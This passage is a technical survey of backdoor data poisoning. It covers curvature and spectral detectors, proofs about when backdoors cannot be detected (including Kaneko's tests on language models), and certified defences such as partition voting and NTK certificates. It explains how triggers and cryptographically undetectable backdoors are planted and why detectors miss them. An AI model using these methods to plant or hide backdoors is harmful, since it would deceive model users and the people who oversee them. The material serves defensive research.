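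Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) found that neighbouring images with conflicting labels cause high curvature in real networks. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, they ranked training images by the size of the input Hessian at each one, averaged over training. Among the 60 highest-ranked images in CIFAR-100, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, as did 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. When they mislabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set at random, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher curvature than a randomly chosen clean one 97.4% of the time.

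This evidence is indirect, because Garg and colleagues planted no backdoors. A mislabelled photograph shares no feature with the other mislabelled ones, so the network has to memorise each one separately by bending sharply around it. Poisons share a trigger, so a network can learn one rule for all of them. Garg and colleagues also found far fewer of the duplicates when they trained with a penalty on large weights, which discourages memorisation.

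### Curvature away from the trigger point

Even when the clean points are far enough away for the law to hold, low curvature at the peak doesn't mean the model is flat elsewhere. If a trigger of length t raises the prediction by Δ, the slope along the trigger must be at least Δ/t somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one. For the same Δ, a fainter trigger requires a steeper slope.

The two papers' results are compatible because they describe curvature at different points. Granziol and Flynn's formula gives the curvature at the clean image, where a smaller trigger size t needs a larger eigenvalue. The spike law gives the curvature at the triggered image, where, in the near-clone regime, a smaller distance r to the poisons gives a smaller spike. So an attack can have high curvature at the clean image, where the climb begins, and almost none at the triggered image, where it ends.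 A detector could therefore find a near-clone backdoor by looking at clean images, as long as they lie on the slope.

The spike law also leaves out part of the curvature at the trigger point, because its proof keeps the term ∇f ∇fᵀ and drops (f − y)∇²f. In the worked example at r = 0.1, the model predicts 0.80 where the poisons' label is 1, and the dropped term adds about 0.16 to the curvature in every direction, 25 times the spike. The total curvature is therefore not close to zero, but it is nearly the same in all directions, so no eigenvector stands out as the trigger. The dropped term shrinks as the model fits the poisons better. The outlying eigenvalue disappears in the near-clone regime, but a detector that measured the overall amount of curvature might still detect something.

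Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, give older evidence that triggered images do carry a usable signal. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for every image in a class and computed the top eigenvector of the gradients' second-moment matrix, the average of each gradient's outer product with itself. They prove that this eigenvector is the trigger's signal if each poisoned image's gradient is that signal plus random noise of equal strength in all directions, and clean gradients are noise alone. Because the result assumes unlimited data, it holds for any nonzero amount of poison and any nonzero signal.

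In 18 experiments on CIFAR-10, where the trigger was either a single changed pixel or a faint picture over the whole image, the eigenvector resembled the trigger, and the method identified the poisoned class every time. The signal was strongest when Chan and Ong computed the loss for the image's original class instead of the label it carried. A possible reason can be seen with squared loss, whose gradient, (f − y)∇f, almost vanishes when the model already predicts the label y, even where f has a slope. Choosing another label removes that problem, but no choice of label helps if ∇f is zero, as it is at the top of the hill. The method's success therefore suggests that those backdoors were not deep in the near-clone regime, though others may be.

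### The covariance of representations is a different test

The abstract of Granziol's paper calls near-clone attacks "provably spectrally undetectable", but the proof covers only one spectral test, the search for an outlying eigenvalue in the input Hessian. The theorem does not limit the defence of Tran and colleagues, which uses the covariance of learned representations and involves no derivatives of the loss. The paper's lay summary more carefully describes a "twilight zone" in which the attack works but the outlying eigenvalue is too weak to detect.

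Neural collapse could also weaken the representation signal, because it shrinks the distance between the poisons and the clean images of the target class, which the spectral defence relies on. At Granziol's poison fraction, about 450 poisons join 5,000 clean images, so ε, the poisoned share of the target class, is about 8%. He measures an average distance of 1.4 units between the triggered class means and the clean target mean, so the separation adds at most ε(1 − ε) × 1.4² ≈ 0.15 to the variance along the line between the groups. The clean target class has a total variance of about 4.8.

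Whether 0.15 is enough depends on how the total variance of 4.8 is divided among directions. If the clean images vary about equally in a hundred directions, the variance in each is about 0.05, and the poisons determine the top eigenvector. If a single direction at right angles to the separation holds a tenth of the total, its variance is 0.48 and the poisons are hidden. The published figures give only the total, so they don't show whether 0.15 is enough. They also don't show whether Lemma 3.1 applies, because its condition depends on the largest variance in any direction.

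The separation was much larger in the tests by Tran and colleagues, where the gap between poisoned planes and clean birds was nearly nine-tenths of the length of the birds' mean representation. In Granziol's network the gap is roughly a quarter of the mean's length (1.4 against 5.2). However, collapse describes the last layer, and a defender can look at an earlier one, as Tran and colleagues did.

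Training also does not always make poisons collapse onto the target class. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, compared clean and backdoored networks on a measure of how much representations vary within a class, where 0 means complete collapse. On CIFAR-10, poisoning made no significant difference, which is consistent with Granziol's account. On CIFAR-100, the measure was 0.89 for the clean network, 0.92 with a poison fraction of 1% and 0.88 with 5%. Gu and colleagues call this significantly weaker collapse, but the figures move in both directions. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the measure rose from 0.16 to 1.35 at 5% and to 5.06 at 20%. Their poison fractions are shares of the images outside the target class. With dozens of classes, a fraction of 20% means the target class contains far more poisoned images than clean ones, so the attack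 on GTSRB was much heavier than Granziol's.

The training method also affects how easily poisons can be detected. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware training, which favours weights around which the loss stays low. Sharpness-aware training left the poisons' representations further from the centre of the clean target class and easier to separate from it. A defender who has the data can therefore train a network just to expose poisons and then discard it, as the spectral defence already does with its first network. If the defender receives only a finished model, they have to use the representations that the supplier's training produced.

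## Proofs about when backdoors cannot be detected

Granziol's near-clone theorem covers only one test, the search for an outlying eigenvalue in the input Hessian. But a proof that nobody can detect a backdoor has to cover every test a defender might run. One approach is to argue that poisoned data may contain nothing that distinguishes them from clean data. Another is to use cryptography to show that a difference exists but would take an infeasible amount of computation to find.

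### Triggers that are also ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate the first argument by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels. Networks trained on these images tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a photograph of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. But an honestly collected dataset could also contain cats in hats, and a detector can't determine from the data alone whether an attacker put them there.

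Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most injected backdoors have natural counterparts in cleanly trained models.

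These examples show that a detector can't work against every possible trigger without some assumption about the clean data or the attack. They aren't a theorem, and they don't show that a particular trigger is hidden. A single oddly coloured pixel, for instance, has no obvious natural equivalent. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisons separate from clean samples in the learned representations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisons don't help a model classify clean images. The second of these assumptions can be false for clean-label poisons.

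Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". Let g(k) be the average output for the labelled class, on examples with the feature, of models whose training sets contained exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength at k is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

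the gain from one more example. For a successful attack, g has to rise from a low value without poisons to a high value with all of them, so the trigger must be strong somewhere in between. If another equally common feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and the defender has as much reason to worry about it.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack, usually on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, and measured how much each training image affected the prediction on every other one. They prove that if these estimates are accurate and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than other features, the poisons are the set of images that maximises a particular sum of the effects. Finding that set exactly is intractable in general, so the detector uses a greedy search, which the proof doesn't cover.

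The assumption initially failed in one of eight attacks. That attack poisoned 5% of the training set, so a random half contained about 1,250 poisons. That was enough for the networks to learn the trigger completely, so one more poison made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it by looking at the known poisons, which a real defender couldn't do.

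After the detector removed 10% of the training set (20% in the attack that had failed), retrained networks classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly in all eight attacks, compared with 11–76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures restored accuracy on triggered images to above 80% in only three attacks. An earlier defence, based on the assumption that poisons don't help on clean images, did so in seven and reached 71% in the eighth. The new detector was the most reliable, but it required an enormous amount of computation. It also discards images when there is no attack, and in a clean dataset the strongest feature is a legitimate one.

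### Whether the model has room for a second rule

A backdoored classifier has to follow the true rule on ordinary inputs and the attacker's rule on triggered ones. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a class of classifiers contains one that does both. Their attacker knows the data distribution and the true labelling rule, and adds triggered examples with wrong labels, but doesn't control training. The learner picks whichever classifier in the class makes the fewest errors on the training set. Manoj and Blum assume that the class contains the true rule and that the trigger never changes an input's true label.

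Memorisation capacity measures the spare room in a class of classifiers. It is the largest number k of non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, however the sets are labelled, some classifier in the class gives them those labels and still agrees with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1. The sets must therefore consist of inputs that have probability 0 in ordinary data.

For example, suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the classifiers can switch between the two labels at most ten times, and the true rule switches four times. Giving one point the wrong label takes two switches, one before it and one after. The six spare switches are enough for three such points, so the capacity is at least 3. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional data that occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, and a trigger in an unused direction exploits this capacity.

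Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the hypothesis class can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs. The number of poisons the attack needs depends on the complexity of the class and the desired attack success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction of the training set can be arbitrarily small. If the class has memorisation capacity k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

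They also prove that no attack can meet their definition of success when the capacity for triggered inputs is zero. In that case, any classifier that gives triggered inputs the attacker's label must also be wrong on some ordinary inputs. A large enough clean dataset will include some of those inputs, so no classifier can fit both the clean data and the poisons.

This definition is strict because it excludes attacks that reduce clean accuracy even slightly. In the Gaussian model of Seddik and Seddik, clean data have some probability everywhere, so a linear classifier can't change its predictions in any region without losing some clean accuracy. The backdoor still works because a strong trigger moves inputs to places where clean data are extremely rare. The theorem doesn't cover this model, since its classes overlap and no classifier fits them perfectly. But the model suggests that zero capacity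 may only force the attacker to accept a loss of clean accuracy too small to notice.

Memorisation capacity determines only whether an attack is possible. To show when a defender can detect one, Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows the full set of possible triggers. A robust classifier must then give an image the same label with and without any of these triggers. If clean aeroplanes are labelled "aeroplane" and triggered ones "bird", no robust classifier can fit both, so a defender can detect enough poison from the high training loss. In their tests on MNIST, this loss rose with the poison fraction.

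The paper then links filtering to robust learning. An algorithm that removes enough poisons while keeping nearly all the clean data can be turned into one that learns a robust classifier, provided poisons make up at most a third of the training set. Conversely, a robust learner can be turned into a filter if poisons make up at most a sixth and the learner tolerates twice that share. The two problems therefore need similar amounts of data. They also need similar amounts of computation if the learner can efficiently minimise the robust training loss, which Manoj and Blum warn may be intractable. Under these conditions, a defender can't avoid the difficulty of filtering by using robust training instead. The result doesn't cover the hat example unless the defender includes hats among the possible triggers.

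### Undetectability from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves much stronger impossibility results, but for an attacker who controls the training. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

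A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The detector can only query the model in the black-box version, but also sees the weights and training data in the white-box version.

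The black-box theorem makes the standard assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Under this assumption, an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor with any training procedure. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.

The white-box theorem is about random Fourier features, a method that approximates a model with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²). The method trains only the output layer of a network whose single hidden layer consists of cosine functions with random weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The theorem covers spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which are efficient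 algorithms, and any future efficient detector.

In this theorem, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the user's own clean data and tampers only with the random numbers that determine the hidden weights. A filter therefore has no poisons to find, and a user can block this attack by generating the random numbers themselves. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose hidden layer is then trained, as it is in most networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive that training.

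They briefly consider whether data poisoning could also be undetectable, and write that the spectral defence of Tran and colleagues suggests such strategies "likely fail to be undetectable". This is a conjecture, and the later tests in which that defence missed most or all of the poisons weaken the evidence for it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Two of the same researchers later showed that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

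The method comes from an older idea about correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers modulo n gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To add x and y, one can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum.

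The same idea works for a model when the true labels are close to a linear function and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region. Suppose the attacker corrupts the model's answer at a chosen input x*. To estimate the label at x* without using that answer, the defender draws two random points that lie on a line with x*, each uniformly distributed over the region, and queries the model at both. Since the model is accurate on almost all inputs, both predictions are probably good. The defender extrapolates linearly from the two predictions to x*, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

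This method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the input dimension n. However, extending the line magnifies errors by a factor proportional to n. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic version needs a model accurate to δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/61,440 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. An improved version reduces the magnification if the noise in the true labels is benign. Goldwasser and colleagues also treat labels close to a polynomial, and a family of functions of yes-or-no inputs that includes shallow decision trees. For that family, the defender can produce an entire clean model.

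The defender doesn't need to trust the supplier, because the defence only requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample. The security assumption is about the true labels, which an attacker can't change. Labels of photographs have no known structure of this kind in terms of pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

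### Which classes of functions can be defended

A defender can also examine each input as it arrives instead of judging the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a given class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
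3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that gives a different answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random draw in step 2 is essential. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could start with a function that has an exception at x* and then remove the exception. The clean and backdoored functions would then look alike, and even a defender with unlimited computing power could do no better than guess.

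Without limits on computation, how well a defender can detect a backdoor depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's best probability of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to VC × ε, or one half if that is larger. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that probably none of them is altered, and uses the function's answers on them to predict its answer on the suspect input. This prediction is wrong with probability at most about 5 × VC × ε. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's answer. A backdoor that changes very few inputs is therefore easier to catch, because the function's answers on those inputs differ from what a learner would infer from its other answers.

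The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so efficiently learnable classes are also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse is not always true by constructing an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence is as fast as evaluating the tree once. A backdoor that affects few inputs has to sit at the end of a long branch, so the defender rejects inputs that land unusually deep in the tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input reaches a depth of 20 or more is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

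The negative result concerns polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed size. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a method of scrambling programs) exist, no efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. The attacker in this proof writes the backdoored function directly, so it need not be a function that training would produce.

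### What applies to an attacker who can change only the data

Several of these proofs depend on powers that a data poisoner lacks.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Bearing on an attacker who can change only the data |
|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | The training data | Applies directly, as an argument from examples |
| Manoj and Blum | Added training examples with wrong labels | Applies directly to dirty-label poisons, but not to clean-label ones |
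| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | The finished model, or the random numbers used in training | The impossibility proofs don't apply |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | The finished model | The defence still works if its conditions hold and any labelled samples it uses are clean |
| Christiano and colleagues | The choice of function | The defences can carry over, but the impossibility proof doesn't |

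Christiano and colleagues' game is a better model of targeted poisoning, such as gradient matching on a randomly chosen test image, than of triggers, because a triggered image isn't a random draw from ordinary data. Even for targeted poisoning, the guarantee is hard to apply to neural networks, because their VC dimension is at least of the order of their number of weights. For a network with ten million weights, ε, the rate at which the clean and backdoored networks may disagree, would have to be far below one in ten million. Two networks trained on the same clean data usually disagree much more often than that.

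*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who controls only the training data. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggered, and the rule enters training only through the labels of examples. If training succeeds, the model applies the rule to new inputs, so it has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples, each labelled as triggered or not, can run the same training and recover the rule. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

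Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each trigger was a sequence of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule applied the same check to a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, taken modulo 1,024. The figures below are for 10,000 triggered training examples, and 50% is chance.

| Secret rule | Accuracy of the attacker's model on new inputs | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
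|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule. In three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the defender's accuracy was also nearly the same as the attacker's. These tests illustrate the proof but add little to it, since ordinary training was already known to struggle with rules like the hard one.

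Even with this proof, the defender still has to obtain labelled triggers. Kaneko tried to get them from the backdoored model, using an existing method that searches for inputs that set off the backdoor. When the trigger was a combination of up to eight text strings, this worked with at most about three times as many samples, but with ten strings most runs failed. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule, not noticing that one exists. A hat rule is easy to learn once someone has labelled the hats as triggers, but nothing in the data alone would lead anyone to label them that way.

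The proof also requires the poisons to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. It therefore does not cover poisons optimised against a secret, attacks that use a faint trigger in training and a strong one at test time, or hidden-trigger attacks, whose trigger never appears in the training set.

Nobody appears to have proved that an attacker who controls only the training data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Peinemann and colleagues call provably undetectable poisoning triggers an open challenge. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which hides backdoors directly in a model's weights, notes that earlier poisoning attacks are not formally guaranteed to evade every efficient detector. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and Gallagher (2025) claim a theoretical bound on the detection rate.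 They reason that a poison can work only if the poisoned and clean data are statistically dependent, but concede that some assumption about how poisons affect a model may be inevitable.

Seddik and Seddik point out that the results of Manoj and Blum, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), and Khaddaj and colleagues don't give the trade-off between poison fraction and trigger strength. A defender therefore can't use these results to work out how few the poisons must be to escape a particular detector.

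## Defences that do not need to find the poisoned samples

A defender who can't find the poisons can still train on the suspect data in a way that limits how much a few samples can change the model. The defender doesn't have to know which class the attacker chose, but this protection usually lowers accuracy, even when the data are clean.

### Penalising sensitivity to the input

A faint trigger changes the input a little and the prediction a lot. Granziol makes this kind of sensitivity expensive by training on

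average of L + (κ/2) · average of ‖∇L‖²,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

He analyses the penalty in kernel ridge regression, where it applies to the slope of the prediction f at the training points. If αᵀGα is the sum of the squared slopes, minimising the penalised squared error gives

(K + cI + κK⁻¹G)α = y.

Granziol's equation has G where K⁻¹G belongs, but his main conclusion still holds. The model's effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns it can fit, fall as κ grows. Without the slope penalty, they equal the trace of K(K + cI)⁻¹.

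For the exponential kernel, he treats the penalty as equivalent to a longer length scale, with ℓ² replaced by ℓ² + bκ, where b is a positive constant that depends on the data. The penalty and the longer length scale both suppress rapid variation in f more than slow variation. For two training points one unit apart and c = 0.1, raising the length scale from 1 to 3 cuts the degrees of freedom from 1.74 to 1.30, so the model is much less able to give the two points different labels.

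A small example shows why this weakens a poison. Ten clean training points with label −1 lie at the same location, and a single poison with label +1 lies one unit away, at the triggered input. As before, c = 0.1.

| Length scale | Score at the clean points | Score at the triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.98 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.91 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.86 | −0.32 |

Penalising steep changes in f makes the function smoother, so it can't take very different values at two nearby points, and the ten clean points outweigh the poison. The fit to the clean points also gets worse, because the penalty acts on every steep change in f, including those the model needs to separate two similar classes.

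Granziol gives a different reason, but it has the effect of the length scale backwards. A longer length scale makes the near-clone regime easier to reach, because that regime requires the triggered input to be close to the poisons relative to ℓ. By his formula, doubling ℓ makes the spike in the input Hessian 16 times smaller for the same shift in the prediction. But his experiments don't show backdoors becoming harder to see. On CIFAR-10, with 2% of the images outside the target class poisoned, the largest overlap between the trigger and an eigenvector was 0.95 with a penalty and 0.38 without one. The penalty probably also flattens the clean background, which would make the trigger stand out more.

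### What longer training does to the penalty

Granziol tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips, again poisoning 2% of the images outside the target class (1.8% of the whole training set). He trained some networks for 90 passes over the data and others for 450.

| Penalty κ | Clean accuracy, 90 passes | ASR, 90 passes | Clean accuracy, 450 passes | ASR, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
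| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

Only one of the six settings stopped the attack, and it also had the lowest clean accuracy. Training that network longer recovered 3.9 percentage points of accuracy (about 2% according to the paper's text) but raised the ASR from 7% to 71%. The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the penalty and augmentation together produce the first known neural networks that are "immune to data poisoning".

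In one comparison, longer training slightly improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). At an ASR of 82%, clean accuracy was 80.9% after 90 passes and 82.3% after 450 passes with a stronger penalty. But at an ASR of about 71%, the two schedules gave nearly the same accuracy.

One possible reason for the backdoor's return is that the penalty is on ∇L, which almost vanishes on an image that the model already fits, even where f is steep (discussed for squared loss in the section on the input Hessian). A network that trains for longer fits more of its images, including the poisons, so the penalty on them weakens. The kernel analysis avoids this problem because it penalises the slope of f itself.

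The experimental design may also exaggerate the effect. The attack on these networks poisoned a new selection of images on every pass, so about 84% of the images outside the target class had carried the trigger at least once after 90 passes, and nearly all had after 450. An attacker who can only alter a stored dataset would have the same 900 poisons throughout. The results in the table therefore apply to an attacker with access to the training program, and longer training might have a different effect on a network trained with a fixed poisoned set.

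Granziol also claims to prove that the penalty shrinks the model's sensitivity during training, fastest along the directions where sensitivity is large. The proof covers only the part of each training step that comes from the penalty. The other part, from the ordinary loss, increases sensitivity to anything that helps fit the labels, including a trigger. The full claim can't hold in general, because a network whose output doesn't depend on its input starts with no sensitivity and could never learn if sensitivity could only shrink.

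He claims that every defence must trade some accuracy for safety, but his theorem covers only this penalty. In tests by Tran and colleagues, filtering stopped the attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

### Data augmentation on its own

Granziol reports that random crops and flips, which are already a standard part of training, mitigate the backdoor only when combined with the gradient penalty. With both, an attacker must poison a much larger fraction of the training data than with the penalty alone.

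This test may understate what augmentation can do against a poisoned dataset. The code printed with the paper crops and flips each image before adding the trigger, so augmentation never moves the trigger or cuts it off. A defender who augments images that already contain the trigger would sometimes do both. The attack might still work, because a network can learn to recognise a small shape in several positions and crops leave most of an image intact.

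Augmentation worked better against the gradient-matching poisons of Geiping and colleagues, which depend on precise pixel changes, but only until the attackers accounted for it. Neither result covers stronger augmentation, such as blending pairs of training images and their labels.

### Certificates from voting

Augmentation and gradient penalties do not guarantee protection against new attacks. A certificate gives a number r for a single prediction and guarantees that changing up to r training samples, in any way the certificate covers, would not change that prediction.

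Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by training many networks on separate parts of the data.

1. Compute a number from each training image, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the image to one of k groups.
2. Train one network on each group.
3. Give every test image to all k networks and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

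A sample's group must depend only on its image. Adding or removing a sample then can't move others between groups, so it changes only one group and at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample is enough to control a network's vote.

For example, 31 of 50 networks vote "deer", 12 vote "truck" and 7 vote for other classes. Each poison can turn one vote for deer into a vote for truck, which reduces the lead of 19 by two. After nine poisons the count is 22 to 21, so deer still wins, and after ten it is 21 to 22. The certificate for this image is nine. The same argument applies when the defender counts the votes of networks trained on the suspect data. If the suspect set differs from the clean one by at most nine added or removed samples, networks trained on the clean set would also have chosen deer.

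An altered image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so a certificate of nine covers four altered images.

Levine and Feizi report the median certificate, the number of changes at which half of test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Networks | Training images per network | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
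| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of networks, so a large certificate requires many networks, each trained on little data. On MNIST, a network can learn something useful from 20 digits. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate is nine images, or 0.018% of the training set, and clean accuracy is about 22 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary networks tested by Tran and colleagues. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 dirty-label poisons to backdoor an ordinary network on the same dataset, far more than the certificate covers. The certificate is only a lower limit, though, so the voting networks might survive larger attacks.

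The vote on a triggered image is certified in the same way as any other, but the proof shows only that poisoning didn't change the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee therefore protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail on networks trained on clean data. The tennis-ball trigger from the previous section works even on those networks.

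Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then trust the images and learn a representation from all of them without using labels, so each voter needs labels only for its own group. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified predictions against a median of 392 changed labels, at 89.0% clean accuracy. These certificates don't cover dirty-label backdoors, which change the images as well.

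Later work improves the voting scheme or extends it to other data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data more finely and uses each sample in several voters, so each voter has more training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction needs at least n clean samples, a training set of N samples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisons. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the voters need as little data as possible, so better certificates would have to come mainly from more data-efficient learners.

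For graphs, where samples are linked, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each link to a group by the features of the two nodes it joins, so changing one link still affects only one group. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts voting to models that write text. It computes the smallest number of poisons that could make the model produce a specific harmful word or phrase. In one test, it certified more than 90% of outputs against nine poisons over stretches of at least 20 tokens (word fragments). It also certified an AI agent's choice of software tools with 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

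### Certificates from random noise

Another family of certificates comes from averaging a model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of the data. The noise makes the clean and poisoned datasets hard to distinguish, so a small change to the data can't change the predicted class if it leads by a wide margin. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random subsets of the training data with noise on the images, the labels and the test input. Its certificate sets separate limits on the number of altered training samples and on the size of the changes to each image, each label and the test input.

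Against backdoors, voting certifies only that poisoning didn't change the prediction for the triggered image. Rose and Oprea can certify that a prediction stays the same when the attacker alters both the training set and the test image, as long as the trigger is small enough. Their attacker can alter samples but not add or remove any.

Adding noise can reduce accuracy and require a lot of computation. An earlier method of this kind added noise to every training image at once. According to Levine and Feizi, its largest certificate on 13,007 images of two handwritten digits covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across the training set.

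### Certificates for very wide networks

Voting treats each network as a black box and assumes that one poisoned sample can control it. We can often prove stronger guarantees if we can calculate how a model responds to changes in its training data. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes this calculation possible for very wide networks, because such a network, trained with a suitable loss, gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the NTK.

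Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, test whether any permitted change to the training data could reverse a prediction. Checking each change directly would require training a new model every time. For an SVM, however, a short list of equations and inequalities identifies the trained model, so a single optimisation problem can cover both the poisons and the weights. The researchers bound how far the poisons can change each entry of the kernel, then use integer variables to put the problem in a form that standard software can solve. If the sign of the prediction stays the same even in the worst case, the prediction is certified.

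The certificate assumes that the attacker can change the features of a given share of the samples, each by a limited amount, and for a backdoor can also alter the test input. It assumes that the labels stay correct, so it covers clean-label poisons but not dirty-label ones. It is also conservative, because the bounds on the kernel allow combinations of kernel values that no real poison could produce. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives exact certificates for changed labels, meaning the largest number of label changes that cannot alter a prediction. Both methods become impractical beyond a few hundred labelled training points.

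Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the label certificate fast enough for CIFAR-10 by penalising large weights very strongly. They prove that a strong enough penalty gives every training point the same weight, whatever the labels. With two classes, the prediction is then the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, xᵢ), where Q(t, xᵢ) is the NTK similarity between the test input t and training point xᵢ.

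The best attack is easy to find, because changing a label only reverses the sign of one term in the sum that determines the prediction. Suppose seven training points contribute 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.4, which add up to 2.8. Changing the label behind the largest term reduces the sum by 1.8, to 1.0, and changing the next one makes it −0.6. Two changes reverse the prediction and no single change can, so the exact certificate is one changed label.

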